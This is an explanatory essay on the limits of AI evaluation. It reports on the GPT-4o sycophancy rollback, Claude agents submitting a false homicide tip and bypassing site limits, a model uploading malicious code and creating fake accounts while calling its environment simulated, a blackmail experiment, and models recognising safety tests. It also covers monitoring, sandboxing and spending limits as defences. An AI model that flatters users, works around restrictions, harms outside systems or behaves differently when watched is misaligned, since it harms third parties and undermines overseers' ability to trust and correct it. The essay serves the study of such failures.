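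A developer may also not know which abilities to test. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can type anything into a language model, so some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

### The faster fall of 2026

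On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a huge amount of text, a simpler and "less interpretable process". He proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure when setting safety standards.

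Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-back code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the earlier period and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

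This is consistent with the scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the computing used to train it when the method stays the same. The trend over the years also depends on new methods and company spending. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. That is plausible, although it rests partly on guesses about which models the chart shows. Whatever the cause, anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong about 2026.

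Loss misses much of the improvement between models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and to be helpful and honest. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with public weights and the same loss, scores on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

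Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The forecast for programming problems is a partial exception, but he is right about most of the abilities that matter. According to Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. A developer can therefore learn which abilities come with a given loss by testing one such model, but usually can't predict them beforehand.

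### The update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI regularly updated the model's personality and helpfulness through post-training, which follows the initial training, or pretraining. In post-training, the model first learns from examples of good replies. It then writes its own replies, a program rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

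OpenAI explained what went wrong with the April update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

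The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on standard sets of questions, including those that tested behaviour. The safety tests dealt mostly with attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and users seemed to like the new one. Experienced staff talked to the model too. Some were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had discussed this risk in GPT-4o before and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not test for it.

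The test results were good but a few testers were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to release the update. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything. It also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

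By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, as in this invented example. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and popularity for the rest, the honest reply scores 7.2 and the flattering one 5.8. A change that lowers the weight of quality to 70% still leaves the honest reply ahead, at 6.8 to 6.2. But two such changes together lower it to 60%, which puts the flattering reply ahead, at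 6.6 to 6.4.

### What the tests justified

Before the release, OpenAI had good reason to believe the new version would do well on the kinds of questions in its tests, and that most people would like it in short-term use. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts of the update suggests that either belief was false. But it had no good reason to believe the model would disagree with users when they were wrong, or refuse to encourage them when they described something dangerous.

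The user trial could not have supplied that reason. People give a thumbs-up to replies that flatter them as well as to replies that help them, and the update had trained the model to earn those clicks. The trial would therefore be expected to go well even if the model had become only more flattering. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy hearing that her plan is brilliant, then regret acting on that praise a month later, after she has spent her savings.

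The expert testers had better evidence, although it was vague. Deep Blue's makers investigated when their grandmaster disliked a move, and often found that the move was sound. OpenAI could similarly have asked its testers to collect replies that felt wrong and measured how common they were. Sycophancy was common enough for ordinary users to notice within a weekend, so a few hundred suitable questions would probably have revealed it.

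Being able to reverse a decision is a good reason to accept more uncertainty, which is why a company can reasonably try out a new writing style on its users. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision, since it could undo the update and did so within days. But restoring the old model didn't undo what people had done on the new one's advice. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had received dangerous encouragement, that would have been 5,000 people.

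OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later concluded that no release is small. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The uses its tests covered no longer matched what people were doing.

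### Why a good score doesn't settle the rest

Training can only reward what the scoring detects, and different habits can earn the same score. Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions, and the raters are right about all of them. A model that gives the true answer and a model that gives whatever answer the rater believes both get full marks. The ratings can't be used to tell the two habits apart, but the difference matters when a user holds a false belief. If the raters are wrong about 20 questions, the truthful model scores 980 and the agreeable one still scores 1,000, so training favours the agreeable one.

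Developers often adapt a general model to one kind of work by training it further, which they call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues drew attention to cases in which narrow fine-tuning led to broad misbehaviour, an effect that researchers now call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the fine-tuned model answers some test questions much worse than others. A developer who checked only the narrow task would miss the misbehaviour, and one who checked a few unrelated questions might happen to choose those that the model still answers well.

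Zhang and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid the effect. In one case they varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The bad behaviour was apparently not just an unlucky result of one training run.

More encouragingly, they could predict how well the model would behave on each test question after fine-tuning. They did this using the numbers that the original model's units produced as it read the question. So the spread of bad behaviour follows some regular pattern, even if nobody could have guessed it by reading the training examples. To use the pattern, though, a developer first has to suspect a problem and write questions that might reveal it.

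### Forecasting rare replies

Some bad replies are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean replies rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a popular chatbot answers billions of questions. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe reply nearly every time and a dangerous one occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from a small test by estimating the probability of a bad reply to each question, even if none has appeared.

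Jones and colleagues then look only at the riskiest questions. Suppose the worst question in a set of 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a bad reply, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand (10^−3) chance. The exponent has halved. They found that the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this example, the next two values would be 10^−1.5, or about 3%, for 10,000 questions and 10^−0.75, or about 18%, for 100,000. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong, but could still forecast that at least one question among 100,000 would produce a bad reply nearly a fifth of the time.

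In practice they fit the curve to the ten riskiest questions in the test. They tried this on Claude models with questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of the single riskiest question, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are worse for safety because they make a model look less dangerous than it is.

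A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, since the true rate could be one failure in 1,000 when the forecast is one in 10,000. But a developer whose tests found no failures can still learn from such a forecast that failures are likely after release, and can fix the model first.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their questions, and they point out that attackers may adapt, as KataGo's opponents did. The method also does not account for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone must define the bad behaviour first, so OpenAI could not have used the method to detect sycophancy without deciding to look for it. The flattery was so common that OpenAI would hardly have needed the method to find it once it looked.

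### What training tells designers

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much designers can know from having trained a model. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of building them. In their view, developers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the result, so they don't know what the system will pursue once it has new options. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave their descendants a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would not have predicted this.

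In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more influence over a network than evolution or parents have over a person. Training adjusts every weight directly towards the behaviour that developers want. Developers can also run the network in as many artificial situations as they like, and inspect and change its internal state. Belrose and Pope add that human values are common knowledge and appear throughout the text that models learn from, so a model should learn them early, before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

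The GPT-4o update gives each side some support. OpenAI trained for helpful, popular replies and unintentionally got a model that encouraged people's bad ideas, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account. But the model did roughly what its reward signals favoured, and someone who knew about the thumbs-up signal could have guessed the direction of the change. OpenAI also identified a likely cause within about a week. These points fit Belrose and Pope's view that training shapes behaviour in an orderly way, although OpenAI ended the problem by reverting to an older model, not by correcting the new one.

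The main disagreement is about situations that developers can't test in advance. Belrose and Pope are right that the comparison with evolution leaves out testing, since natural selection could not check how people would behave in a supermarket. But testing helps only if developers think of the right situation, and OpenAI did not think of this one even though it had discussed the risk. With an ordinary chatbot, users can report a mistake and the company can correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about systems so capable that nobody could correct them after the first serious mistake, and a chatbot's record is weak evidence for either side about such systems.

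Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel object to how both sides often talk. In their 2026 preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that people do understand these networks, because engineers designed the units and know both the network's task and the function it is meant to approximate. In their view, anyone who understands one unit understands the mechanism of thousands, and only the data that training has compressed into the weights remains unknown. They regard talk of mysterious digital minds as mysticism.

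They are right that nothing in a network is beyond ordinary science, and their list of what engineers know is correct. But OpenAI knew everything on that list about GPT-4o and still released the update. It lacked an intermediate kind of knowledge, of the methods the network had learned for turning a question into an answer. Someone trying to beat a chess program gains much more from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead than from knowing that it plays chess and runs on a processor.

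Researchers have worked out a few of these methods. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* gives the example of addition. A language model can't have memorised every possible sum, so it must calculate them somehow. It appears to represent numbers as positions on a circle or spiral and to add them by turning. On a dial with ten marks, turning 3 marks and then 7 more leads back to 0, which is the last digit of 73 + 37. Nobody programmed this method, and researchers discovered it only by examining the network's internal calculations. When people asked the model how it had got its answer, it instead described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. Asking GPT-4o whether it was flattering its users would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing it.

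## Claude agents on live websites in 2026: when tests differ from use

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to click buttons, fill in forms and run programs. After each step it reads the result and chooses the next step. It can therefore do harm directly, whereas ChatGPT's flattery could do harm only if somebody acted on it. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models, working as agents, did things on other people's websites that nobody at Anthropic had intended.

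### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form as if it might know something about one of the cases, and submitted it.

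The tip went to the site's spam and never reached a detective. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

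Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes incidents in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on somebody else's server, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

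The Philadelphia tip doesn't obviously fit that description. Fortune mentions no obstacle in Claude's way, and an agent that has to invent something to do on a page for murder tips may well invent a tip. Nobody could have predicted that this particular page would come up, but anyone who sends an agent to random pages with instructions to use them can expect it to eventually reach a form where submissions have real consequences, much as anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on the workmen's lamps in Edinburgh.

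Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes what happened, but the tip did no damage because the police site had marked it as spam, which Anthropic had not arranged and could not have counted on. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

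### Right once and right every time

Someone who lets an agent act can't discard its mistakes the way the novelist could discard bad plot ideas. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments for a small business, and each correct one saves £5 worth of work. It gets 999 right and sends £20,000 to a fraudster. The business ends up about £15,000 worse off, despite the agent's 99.9% success rate.

An agent with a browser can also make a wider range of mistakes than a driverless car. Waymo's cars act without asking anyone, but they can only steer, brake and accelerate. The agent can use almost any form on the web, and each action changes what it will face next. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the general point that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

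For such work, a designer wants to know that the agent will get things right every time, and a good average score is poor evidence of that. Suppose a model answers 97% of a test's questions correctly each time it takes the test. If testers give it the test ten times and count only the questions it gets right every time, its score might fall to 86%.

The model failed at least once on 14% of the questions. If it had failed the same 3% every time, both scores would have been 97%. So on at least 11% of the questions, it answered correctly on one try and wrongly on another, and a tester who asked each question only once would have recorded most of these as successes. A customer who gives an agent the same job every day can see it fail even if it did the job perfectly the first time.

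Consistency matters for an agent's conduct as well as for its accuracy. An agent that cheats in fewer than 1% of test runs may cheat only on one kind of task, just as the e-mail filter made its mistakes on the Welsh messages.

### A model that suspects a test

Anyone who relies on test scores, even consistent ones, assumes that later cases will resemble the tested ones. For driverless cars, that assumption could fail if the roads or the software changed. OpenAI did not catch the GPT-4o update's flattery in testing because nobody had thought to look for it. With recent models, a test can cover the right situation and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently.

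AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has similarly found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

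Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves, and in 960 of the runs it considers that it might be in a test. By the rule of three, the testers can rule out a failure rate above 0.3% across runs like these 1,000. But only 40 of the runs show how the model acts when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test, and they rule out only a failure rate above about 7%. If the model seldom thinks it might be in a test during ordinary use, the 7% limit is the one that matters to its users. Even that limit may be too low, since the 40 runs could be unusual in other ways.

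None of this shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Considering that one might be in a test is also weaker than concluding it, and if a model raises the possibility just as often while serving real customers, doing so doesn't distinguish tests from use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. That deception required the software both to recognise a test and to change how the car ran, and the 96% figure is evidence only of recognition.

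Some evidence suggests that a model behaves differently when it considers its situation real. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude in a fictional company where it had an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and told it to judge first whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. Unlike the Swedish trial, which assigned women to groups at random, the experiment did not assign Claude's judgements at random, so whatever led Claude to call some runs real may also have made blackmail more likely in them.

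Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests, but better scores are hard to interpret when models also recognise the tests more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in later tests because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

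### "It is only a simulation"

Designers can't safely correct for this by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in use than in tests, because in the more serious incidents of 2026, Claude treated the idea that nothing was real as a reason to go ahead.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. Each happened during an exercise in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a practice machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library that programmers everywhere use, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do) that it was in a simulation.

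In July Anthropic had accepted this explanation. It then tested it by restarting the model partway through the incident with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognize that it came from the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

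AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt caused no harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

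They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. This is sound advice. If what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show why it acts, testers can't dismiss an attack just because the model called it pretend. Good behaviour is still weaker evidence than it looks when the model has recognised the test, so good and bad results don't carry equal weight.

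Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its rules. Once it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted in similar ways about 30% of the time across such tests. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to infer from the 30% figure how they would act on real systems.

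### Realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to tell apart from real work, because a model can't act on a difference it can't detect. Developers can copy the clutter of real tasks and make simulated websites respond as real ones would, since a single inconsistency may reveal that it is a test. This assumes that developers know which details a model notices. They must still think of the right situations to test, and Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

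Realism also conflicts with safety. The most realistic test of a web agent uses the live web, where Claude sent its tip to the police. Anthropic has cut off live access in its evaluations, which makes them less dangerous but less like the work customers give Claude.

Developers can also look for evidence in the numbers that a network's units produce as it works. If they find a pattern that appears when a model identifies its situation as a test, they can suppress the pattern, rerun the test and see whether the model behaves worse. This is closer to a proper experiment than sorting runs by what the model writes, because the developers change one thing themselves. But they have to be right about what the pattern represents, and suppressing it may disturb other parts of the calculation.

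The results so far are modest. Anthropic examined Mythos 5 in this way and found signs that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or conflicted with it, but described the evidence as weak. Such findings are useful alongside other evidence, but they aren't yet a reason to release a model that has done badly on everything else, or to ignore a good record.

### Watching agents at work

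A developer can also monitor the agent in use, rather than inferring from tests how it will behave there. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it works and investigating incidents afterwards. A common kind of monitor is a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a program that detects attempts to break out of a test environment. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

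A monitor has to recognise harm in time. Anthropic replayed its incidents and found that its new live monitors caught them reliably. But monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's excuse for the attack, that the environment was simulated, led them to the same conclusion.

Monitoring may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI expected.

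Records that nobody examines don't help much either. Anthropic first looked for cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found three. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. A company can use a search on this scale to learn what its agents have done, but only after the fact.

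### Limiting what an output can affect

A designer who can't predict what an agent will do can restrict what its actions can change. After the July incident, AISI (2026) stated that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing test design.

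Limiting the damage an agent can do can greatly reduce how much we need to know about its behaviour. Suppose a woman lets an agent shop for her with a card that can't spend more than £50 a day. She can lose at most £50 a day, however often the agent makes mistakes. Now suppose she gives it access to an account holding £100,000, which a serious failure would empty. To keep her expected loss to £50 a day, the chance of such a failure must be no more than one in 2,000 each day. By the rule of three, she would need about 6,000 days without a failure, or more than 16 years, to establish that with 95% confidence.

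With the spending limit, she needs to know how the bank's software behaves rather than how a learned network does. Engineers can read and test that software, and sometimes prove things about it. As with Lean's kernel, a small program that people understand provides a guarantee about a large one that they don't, although here the guarantee covers only the size of the loss.

The barrier has to work, however. Anthropic's staff thought its cybersecurity exercises were cut off from the internet as intended, and the company believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if that had been true. A capable agent that tries one approach after another to finish a task may also find a gap in the barrier. In several of the incidents in the October report, Claude got around a restriction. Engineers therefore can't assume that a flaw will stay hidden from an agent because nobody has stumbled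 on it in years.

Limits also have to match the harm. A £50 spending cap would not have stopped the tip in Philadelphia, because submitting the form was free. A rule that an agent may read any page but send nothing would have stopped it, even if no one had thought of murder investigations. But the same rule would stop an agent from booking a train ticket. Asking a person to approve each submission is a compromise, but it works only if she still reads the requests when the agent sends her 200 a day.

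Designers can loosen the limits where mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. An agent might save drafts freely and spend small sums on its own, but wait for approval before it contacts anyone new. To set these limits, designers have to know which actions are harmless, and on the open web that depends on who receives the forms the agent submits.
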